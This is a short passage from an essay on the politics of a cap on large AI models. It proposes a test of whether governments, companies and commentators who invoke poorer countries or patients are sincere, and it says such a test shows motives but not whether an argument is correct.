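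Governments that support a strict cap deserve the same scrutiny. A leading state may say it is protecting vulnerable countries while it keeps its own large models and stops others from catching up. If it means what it says, it should be willing to guarantee access to those models, contribute to compensation and give poorer countries a vote on the cap.

Caring about poorer countries does not commit anyone to a higher cap. The Group of 77 passes the test because it asks for funding and support, but it has not called for a higher or lower cap. MK, the Indian columnist who favours a pause, also passes, by asking for wider access and public computing power.

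The test is about motives and cannot show whether an argument is correct. A selfish company may still be right that a cap is too strict. To judge the argument, governments would need to know which benefit requires a model above the cap, how likely that model is to provide it, and whether an exemption for medical research would be enough. A speaker who rejects such an exemption and insists on a higher cap for all models is probably not mainly concerned about patients.
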